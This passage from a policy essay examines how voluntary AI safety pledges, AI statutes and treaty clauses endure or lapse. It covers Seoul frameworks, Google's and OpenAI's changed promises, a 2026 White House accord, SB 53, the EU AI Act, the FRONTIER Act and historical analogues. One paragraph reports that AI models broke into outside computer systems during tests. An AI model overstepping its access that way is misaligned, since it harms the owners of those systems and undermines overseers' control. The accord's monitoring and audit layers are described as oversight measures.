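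The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Their expiry therefore depends on an event, and nobody has the job of deciding whether it has happened. The commitments outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked. But California and the European Union have since passed laws on some of the same issues, so a company could now argue that its commitments have lapsed, or that only a federal rule would end them.

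### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next large set of pledges was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. Each framework had to state the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies agreed to release those thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

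Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by late 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, for a total of eight. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs only in the last days before the French summit. xAI produced a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

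A company can publish a safety framework that promises little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry, so it is more telling that a hypothetical company would have scored 54% by copying the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion.

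The researchers graded what companies had written, not what they did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent, which Google denied.

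The strongest Seoul promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The promise has no exception for careless competitors, but Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what rivals have released. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its pause promise rests on similar reasoning. If every company judges itself against the others, one reckless release can lower the standard for all of them. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so it can avoid breaking the promise by moving them. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear justification. They note that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding unless companies publish a log of changes with their reasons.

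### Promises that Google and OpenAI changed

Google's best-known AI pledge lasted more than six years. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the security certifications it needed, but the pledge had some effect even when it was expensive to keep.

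In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it had ruled out. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should be ahead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that supports national security, among other goals. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer rule out any particular use. Google broke no rule by deleting the list, because the original document had warned that the list might change. Its stated reasons concerned the political situation, and it did not claim that AI weapons were safer than it had thought. By then military customers were also spending far more on AI.

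OpenAI's promise of computing power failed much faster. In July 2023, the company created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Because the pledge didn't cover computing power secured later, it would amount to only 2% of OpenAI's total if that total grew tenfold. Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to its share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

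Nobody outside OpenAI could have measured the shortfall, because the company hadn't said whether the 20% was an annual share or a total spread over the four years, and it published no figures on who used its chips. The public found out only because people left the company and talked to journalists.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. The clause is stricter than the escape clause Anthropic had at the time. OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition still lets OpenAI lower its safeguards almost to the rival's level, and OpenAI itself decides whether all four conditions are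 met.

### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. In the preceding months, several of these companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about a pledge at a state dinner the week before the signing. He then circulated the draft. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos represented Microsoft and Amazon at the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

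*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team should then check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. Finally, an independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

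The accord had no deadlines, penalties or legal force when the companies signed it. Trump called it "morally binding". Some of the steps were things the companies already did or had promised before (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open whether governments should later turn the steps into law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

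The government has followed up more actively than it did in 2023. In mid-October, a task force of senior officials adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. Two officials took charge of a working group on the accord, and another began building a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules.

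On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first dates. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on the last layer is softer, as companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the published deadlines requires a company to reveal what its auditor finds.

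### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

In 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and the safe handling of chemicals. During its first decade, the programme had no independent inspections and no explicit penalties for companies that ignored the codes.

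*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires from factories. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse pollution records had also been more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from looking responsible.

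Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied a longer period and used a method meant to account for differences between companies that join and those that don't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, while pollution across the industry was falling by about 4% a year. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible explanation is that accidents harm the company's own plant and workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, an AI company would be more likely to keep a promise to prevent the theft of its models, which are its main asset, than a promise to prevent harms that fall mostly on strangers.

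American nuclear utilities built a stricter system after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades every plant. The grades affect what a utility pays for insurance, and a federal regulator that can close plants backs the institute. In 1987 the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute later complained directly to the utility's board that the company's response was still inadequate, and top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and argues that the utilities accepted such discipline because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all.

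AI companies may be in a similar position, since a disaster caused by one model could lead to harsh laws for every developer. But the utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories and did not compete. An AI company that helps discipline a rival may look as if it is trying to slow the rival down.

### Climate pledges by banks and an oil company

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in April 2021, began with 43 banks and grew to more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050 and to publish interim targets. Between early December 2024 and early January 2025, the six largest American banks left. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and Republican officials had been threatening members with antitrust investigations. In April 2025, the remaining banks dropped the requirement to align their targets with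 limiting global warming to 1.5°C. More members left anyway, and in October 2025 the alliance voted to shut down.

This pledge may have changed little even while it lasted. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez compared European lending by banks with and without net-zero commitments. They found no sign that the committed banks had withdrawn credit from polluting industries, or that their borrowers had become more likely to set climate targets. The banks could leave at any time without penalty. The only serious threat came from politicians who wanted to punish them for staying. AI companies face the same risk if a government comes to see safety promises as obstruction.

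The British oil company BP made a more concrete promise in 2020, when it said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40% from 2019 levels by 2030. In February 2023, after high energy prices had given it record profits, it reduced the target to 25%. Two years later, under pressure from the activist investor Elliott Management, it abandoned the cut and planned to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, compared with about 2.6 million in 2019. The promise failed even though anyone could monitor BP's production through its accounts. Keeping the promise had become steadily more expensive, and the people with the power to punish BP were shareholders who wanted it to pump more oil.

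### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

Biologists made the best-kept pledge of this kind. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The following February, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments that seemed riskier.

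The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Companies did not depend on those grants but generally followed the guidelines too. Scientists sometimes broke them. In 1980, for example, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the necessary approval, and the NIH took away some of his funding.

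The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1979 as evidence accumulated, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no federal approval. Researchers found that the weakened bacteria they used in the laboratory survived poorly elsewhere and were very hard to turn into a dangerous strain. In 1979, government scientists published an experiment testing one of the original fears. They put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

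This is an excellent precedent for supporters of revisable commitments, but it depended on favourable conditions. The complete pause lasted seven months and came before there was a biotechnology industry with products to delay. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most relied on the same funder. Scientists could also test the main fears directly, and the results were fairly clear. Anthropic's inconclusive studies of biological risk suggest that AI companies will seldom get such clear answers.

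### What the kept pledges had in common

The next table compares these pledges, leaving out the 2026 accord because none of its deadlines has passed.

| Pledge | Could outsiders check it? | Penalty for breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly | Bad publicity | About half of the indicators met |
| Seoul commitment to publish a framework | Yes | Bad publicity | 12 of 20 companies published one |
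| Google's ban on AI for weapons | Partly | Protest by staff | Withdrawn after more than six years |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | No | Loss of staff | Not kept, according to *Fortune* |
| Responsible Care, first decade | Yes, for emissions | None | Slower improvement than non-members |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Yes, by inspection | Higher insurance costs, pressure on the board | Mostly kept |
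| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Partly | None | Disbanded after four years |
| BP's production cut | Yes | None from investors | Reduced, then dropped |
| Genetic engineering guidelines | Yes, by the funder | Loss of grants | Mostly kept, then relaxed on evidence |

Whether companies kept a pledge depended largely on what they had to give up. They usually did what was easy, such as publishing a document or describing what their models could do, and backed out when keeping a promise began to mean giving up oil revenue, military contracts or scarce chips. We would expect this from the example of the company with the failed model.

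Outside monitoring was not enough to make companies keep their pledges. Chemical emissions and BP's production were public, yet the companies still fell short. Monitoring does seem to affect how a company abandons a pledge. BP had to announce and defend each retreat, while OpenAI could deny a team the chips it needed for months without explaining itself to anyone. When a company retreats openly, critics and legislators at least have a chance to respond.

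The two pledges with the best records each had an outside body that could penalize a breach. The NIH could do this through its grants, and the nuclear institute could do it through insurance and the regulator behind it. Nine well-known cases aren't enough to establish how much each factor contributed, particularly because the biologists' promise was also brief and easy to keep. The nuclear case is more useful for AI because the utilities kept submitting to inspections for decades.

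By this measure, the six companies will probably meet the accord's December deadlines, because hiring an auditor costs them very little. They have less reason to obey an auditor who finds a fault that would take months to repair. The government could change that without a new regulator by making a satisfactory audit a condition of its AI contracts, much as the NIH did with its grants. Insurers could do the same by charging companies with poor audits more. Either penalty would have to be large compared with the profits from a leading model. A later administration could also drop the contract condition as easily as this one adopted it.

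## Expiry, review and pre-emption in AI laws

A statute is harder to drop than a contract condition, because a new administration cannot repeal it without the legislature. But legislators have delayed or rewritten several of the first AI statutes before companies had to comply. Some of these laws provide for reviews or adjustable thresholds, and Utah's has a repeal date. The US Congress has also considered bills that would stop states from making certain AI laws.

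### Reviews and delegated powers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has no end date, but Article 112 requires the European Commission to review it on several timetables. Every year, the Commission must consider whether to change the list of banned practices, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, and the list of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. By August 2028, and every four years thereafter, it must report on whether the high-risk list needs new categories and how well supervision is working. Its first report on the whole Act is due by August 2029. The Commission has to propose amendments only if it thinks they are necessary.

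The Commission can use delegated acts to make some changes without a new law. These acts take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. For example, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Article 51 lets the Commission raise or lower that threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list within the existing categories. To remove a use, it must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that the removal would not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission can therefore add uses more easily than it can remove them, although the Parliament and Council can still amend the list without meeting these conditions.

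Article 97 of the EU AI Act limits the Commission's delegated powers to five years, but they renew automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Either body can also revoke them at any time. The powers therefore can't lapse just because legislators are busy, as the American chemical security programme did. The drawback is that nobody has to defend them in a vote, although the Commission must report on them nine months before each period ends, which prompts legislators to reconsider.

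### The delay to the high-risk rules

The first major change to the Act came through an ordinary amendment, long before the first full review. Developers of systems for the listed high-risk uses were supposed to start managing risks, keeping records and providing for human oversight on 2 August 2026. Developers of high-risk AI inside products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys, had another year. Most would have shown compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies were late in writing them.

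In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties should start only once it had confirmed that the standards and other support were ready. This resembled Frazier's sunrise clause, except that the Commission added a final date so that late standards could not postpone the duties forever. The Parliament and Council instead chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

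Some effects of the delay will outlast it. The Act exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply eventually, but a company that sells recruitment software to private employers has sixteen more months to put exempt products on the market. The American assault weapons ban had a similar weakness, because it exempted weapons that people already lawfully owned when it took effect.

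The amendment loosened the Act but also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It kept the duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

### Changing a safety framework in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It does not need to give advance notice or get approval, and the new framework may be weaker than the old one. A company could therefore release a model under the weaker framework before the public sees the justification. But the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer fails to follow its own framework, so a company that wants to depart from a commitment has to revise the framework and publish the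 change.

This duty covers only the framework a company publishes to comply with the statute. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in a document it can revise without triggering the statute. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further on record-keeping, since signatories agree to log how and why their frameworks changed.

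SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update these definitions, but it can't change them itself.

California's legislators chose disclosure partly because they expected to learn from it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the dilemma SB 53 is meant to ease: acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure gives later legislators better evidence for stricter rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But even flexible laws can become fixed in practice.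 Ziosi expects California's first decisions about implementing SB 53, such as how much detail a framework needs, to influence how the state manages AI risks for years.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required disclosure and also forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with provisions close to California's. The amended act drops the ban on release and cuts the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

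The amended RAISE Act applies from January 2027. As in California, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, so New York can update some requirements without a new statute, while California's department can only recommend changes. Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 in 2026, which the American Enterprise Institute groups with the California and New York laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

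### Utah's repeal date and Colorado's replacement

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024, had a sunset clause that would have ended it on 1 May 2025. The act required businesses to tell customers in certain situations that they were dealing with generative AI. It also created an office that could temporarily relax rules for companies testing new products. Before the expiry date, the legislature extended the act to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. Doctors and other licensed professionals, for example, now had to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions.

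Legislators tried a rule, revised it and renewed it for another limited period, which is roughly what supporters of sunsets hope for. However, one year was too short to learn much about the law's effects, and the rule was a modest disclosure requirement with few determined opponents. A law that could stop a company from releasing a valuable model would be a harder test of a sunset provision.

Colorado's more ambitious 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged the legislature to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on a revision at a special session in August 2025, so they delayed it until the end of June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower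 act that starts in January 2027. The new act drops the general duty of care and concentrates on telling people when an automated system has influenced an important decision, explaining bad outcomes and offering human review.

Utah's law, which had an end date, is still in force. Colorado's original law had no end date, but it never applied to anyone.

### What survived the end of President Biden's order

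President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The order had required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting regular, but had not finished it when the administration changed.

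Other parts of Biden's policy survived. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute after the order, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A House draft bill of June 2026 would have established the centre in statute and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The 10²⁶ threshold also reappeared in SB 53 and later in a federal bill. In June 2026, Trump signed his own order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

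The centre lasted because people who disliked the order could still use a body of technical experts. This is a small example of functional entrenchment. The reporting duty had no comparable defenders, because companies had little reason to want it kept and the public had seen almost nothing of what they reported.

### Congress and the state legislatures

Entrenchment usually binds a legislature's own successors, while pre-emption binds other current legislatures, which have their own voters. If a federal law blocks state AI rules and then becomes outdated, only Congress can fix it. An end date on pre-emption gives the states their power back unless Congress votes to extend the pre-emption.

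In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them. Two senators negotiated a five-year version with more exceptions, but the deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws his administration considered burdensome. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has opposed each federal attempt at pre-emption since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state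 AI laws. The argument is strong when applied to the order itself, because a president can't displace a valid state law by order, but an agency sometimes can if Congress has given it the power.

The June 2026 draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have pre-empted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In exchange, it would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and pay for independent audits. The pre-emption would have ended after three years, while the developers' duties would have had no end date.

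Under this arrangement, companies that wanted to stay free of state rules would have had to seek renewal. If Congress did nothing, the states would have regained their powers and the federal safety duties would have continued. Critics still objected. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". Several generations of AI models could also be released in three years, and companies would have had time to campaign for permanent pre-emption.

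### The FRONTIER Act

The pre-emption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no end date, though it covers fewer subjects than the June draft did. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the revised bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The clause would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, external auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the use of AI and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

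| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal duties in exchange | End of pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of May 2025 | Most laws on AI | None | After ten years |
| House draft of June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | Frameworks, incident reports, audits | After three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | None |

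The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the pre-emption clause's targets. The bill's wording is less clear. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court might decide that duties already in force, or duties that match the federal ones, are not new.

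The bill improves on SB 53 by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for every framework. Like SB 53, it would let developers revise their frameworks if they published a justification within 30 days, but the revised frameworks would still have to meet those requirements. The official would have to review the requirements every year and could weaken them only after publishing a proposal and taking comments. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their precautions were adequate, which is a more demanding test than checking whether they had followed their own policies.

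The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply only above certain levels of revenue and AI spending. The official could raise all of these thresholds but not lower them. This is a weakness because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing power, so the computing threshold may need to fall for the law to keep covering dangerous models.

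Suppose a company uses better algorithms to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The federal duties would not apply because the model is below the threshold, which the Commerce Department could not lower. A state could not impose its own disclosure rule either, because the pre-emption clause protects developers of every size. Until Congress acted, nobody could require the company to explain how it managed catastrophic risks. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission could lower the threshold itself.

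The bill does set end dates for emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding. Like the two-year limit on army funding, these limits would make the government justify a strong power repeatedly. But a restriction could also end while the danger remained, if the Secretary lost interest or came under pressure.

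The same part of the bill contains a mild entrenchment clause. It would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly mentioned this section of the bill. The clause would bind presidents and agencies but not later Congresses. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court explained that Congress can override an earlier statute by implication, even if that statute demands an express reference.

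The sponsors argue for pre-emption because companies need one national standard rather than fifty. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

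### Amodei's five principles

When Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's pauses on 30 November, he also proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI, which Parekh (2026) summarises in the newsletter post *AI*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government bodies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their release or further training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. They also could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

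None of the five, as Parekh describes them, is an end date or a scheduled review of the law itself. Some would adapt to new technology anyway, since each new training run would require a new risk assessment. Fixed numbers would become outdated sooner. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor, but the right length depends on how quickly AI research moves and how long thorough tests take. He treats Anthropic's own 14-day wait as an experiment that may grow longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He has good reason to want the same flexibility in a statute, because nobody has yet tried such a wait.

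Amodei also wants federal law to be a floor that states can build on. This would give states a larger role than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June. It called for "surgical" pre-emption that left states free to act outside the safety functions covered by federal law. A floor partly makes up for the missing review clause, because a state could respond to a new danger while Congress was still debating it. But companies would have to follow more than one set of rules, which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to avoid.

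The proposals go well beyond the disclosure laws that Anthropic used to support. Amodei has written that safety advocates, including his company, focused on measures that kept options open, partly because nobody knew what form AI's effects would take. He now considers those measures insufficient. Legislators who passed disclosure laws to prepare for stronger rules will soon have to decide whether they have learned enough to write those rules.

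### Outdated laws and weakened laws

So far, legislators have weakened AI laws before they applied more often than they have left outdated ones in force. The next table shows how long each rule originally gave companies to prepare. The EU periods run from the Act's entry into force.

| Rule | Original time to prepare | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI act | Under two months | Started on time, then narrowed and extended |
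| California's SB 53 | Three months | Started on time |
| EU bans on certain practices | Six months | Started on time |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | One year | Started on time |
| New York's RAISE Act | About a year | Ban on dangerous releases removed before the start date |
| Colorado's 2024 act | About 20 months | Delayed, then replaced before it applied |
| EU duties for the listed high-risk uses | Two years | Delayed by 16 months |

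The rules with the shortest preparation times all started on schedule, while the two with the longest did not. Seven rules are too few to prove that long preparation causes delay, and the slower rules were also more burdensome. Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation. Before a duty applies, companies can avoid the whole expense by getting it postponed, and nobody has yet benefited from it. Once companies have hired staff and changed their systems, they save less by defeating the rule, and some may want their competitors to bear the same expense.

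Legislators sometimes weaken a law for reasons other than industry pressure. The European standards were late, and Polis asked for changes to Colorado's act on the day he signed it. But neither problem required legislators to postpone every duty. They could have started record-keeping and incident reporting on time, for example, and delayed only the duties that depended on missing standards.

The risk of these laws becoming outdated is harder to judge because they are so new. California's first official advice on its definitions is due in January 2027, and the first full review of the EU AI Act is more than two years away. But only a year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi already thinks California will need to respond to the possibility that AI systems fully automate AI research. Thresholds based on computing power will probably be among the first provisions to need changing.

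Review clauses can help with outdated thresholds, but they do little to stop a legislature from postponing a law before anyone has to obey it. Permanent pre-emption would make both problems worse. If Congress passed strong federal duties in exchange for blocking state laws and later delayed those duties, the states would still be unable to act. Congress could prevent this by having pre-emption begin only when the federal duties take effect and end if Congress suspends them.

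## Duration and withdrawal in international agreements

A federal law can bind every AI developer in the United States but not their competitors in China. Governments that want limits to apply everywhere need an international agreement, and each will ask how long the others will keep to it. That usually depends on the duration clause, which determines when the agreement expires, if ever, and the withdrawal clause, which determines how one state may leave while the others stay.

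### Why states accept end dates and exits

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that a promise with no end date is often no more serious than one that expires in five years. She randomly sampled 234 agreements from the United Nations treaty register, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most of them had an end date. The share was just over half for environmental agreements and more than 80% for economic ones, according to her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016).

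Koremenos attributes this to uncertainty. A government may expect to gain from an agreement but fear that a change in prices, technology or politics will turn the gain into a loss. An end date limits how long the government can be bound by a bad agreement, which makes it more willing to sign. To test this, one group of coders judged how uncertain each agreement's effects had been, and a separate group recorded its clauses. Uncertainty was high for 60% of the agreements, and these were more likely to have an end date.

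The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave exporting countries quotas to raise and stabilize the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to preserve their large shares, while many African producers expected to grow. The two sides could not have agreed on permanent quotas, but they accepted temporary ones, which members renegotiated in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%, and the cooperation outlasted each agreement. Koremenos thinks the coffee agreements arguably committed the United States to more than the convention against racial discrimination did, although the convention has no end date.

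Data on the durations states choose don't prove that temporary agreements achieve more. Uncertainty influences that choice, but *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions also matter. End dates do seem to make bargaining quicker. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate, as we would expect if governments bargain harder over terms they must live with for longer.

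Withdrawal clauses involve a similar trade-off. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) explains that an exit option makes joining a treaty less risky, so more states ratify it and they may accept deeper obligations. Once the treaty is in force, the same clause tempts members to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Members that would rather stay have less reason to invest in complying if they expect others to quit. But if negotiators make leaving too hard, they may get no treaty, or one that members widely violate.

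Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 3.5% of the treaties concluded in that period had lost a member this way. Omitting a withdrawal clause doesn't reliably keep states in, since Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no such clause. Averell Schmidt found that after a state withdrew from a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. Losing those agreements might deter a government from leaving a fisheries treaty, but probably not from leaving an AI treaty if it expected to gain a lasting military lead.

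### Making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent

Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which took effect in 1970, five nuclear powers promised not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty with no end date. According to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, America's European allies objected that nobody could predict how nuclear technology would develop. West Germany feared that its industry would fall behind, and an Italian delegate warned that an "iron corset" might burst if later generations could not adjust it.

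The negotiators settled on 25 years, about as long as the nuclear age had then lasted. A majority of members would then decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The clause did not give them the option of letting it lapse.

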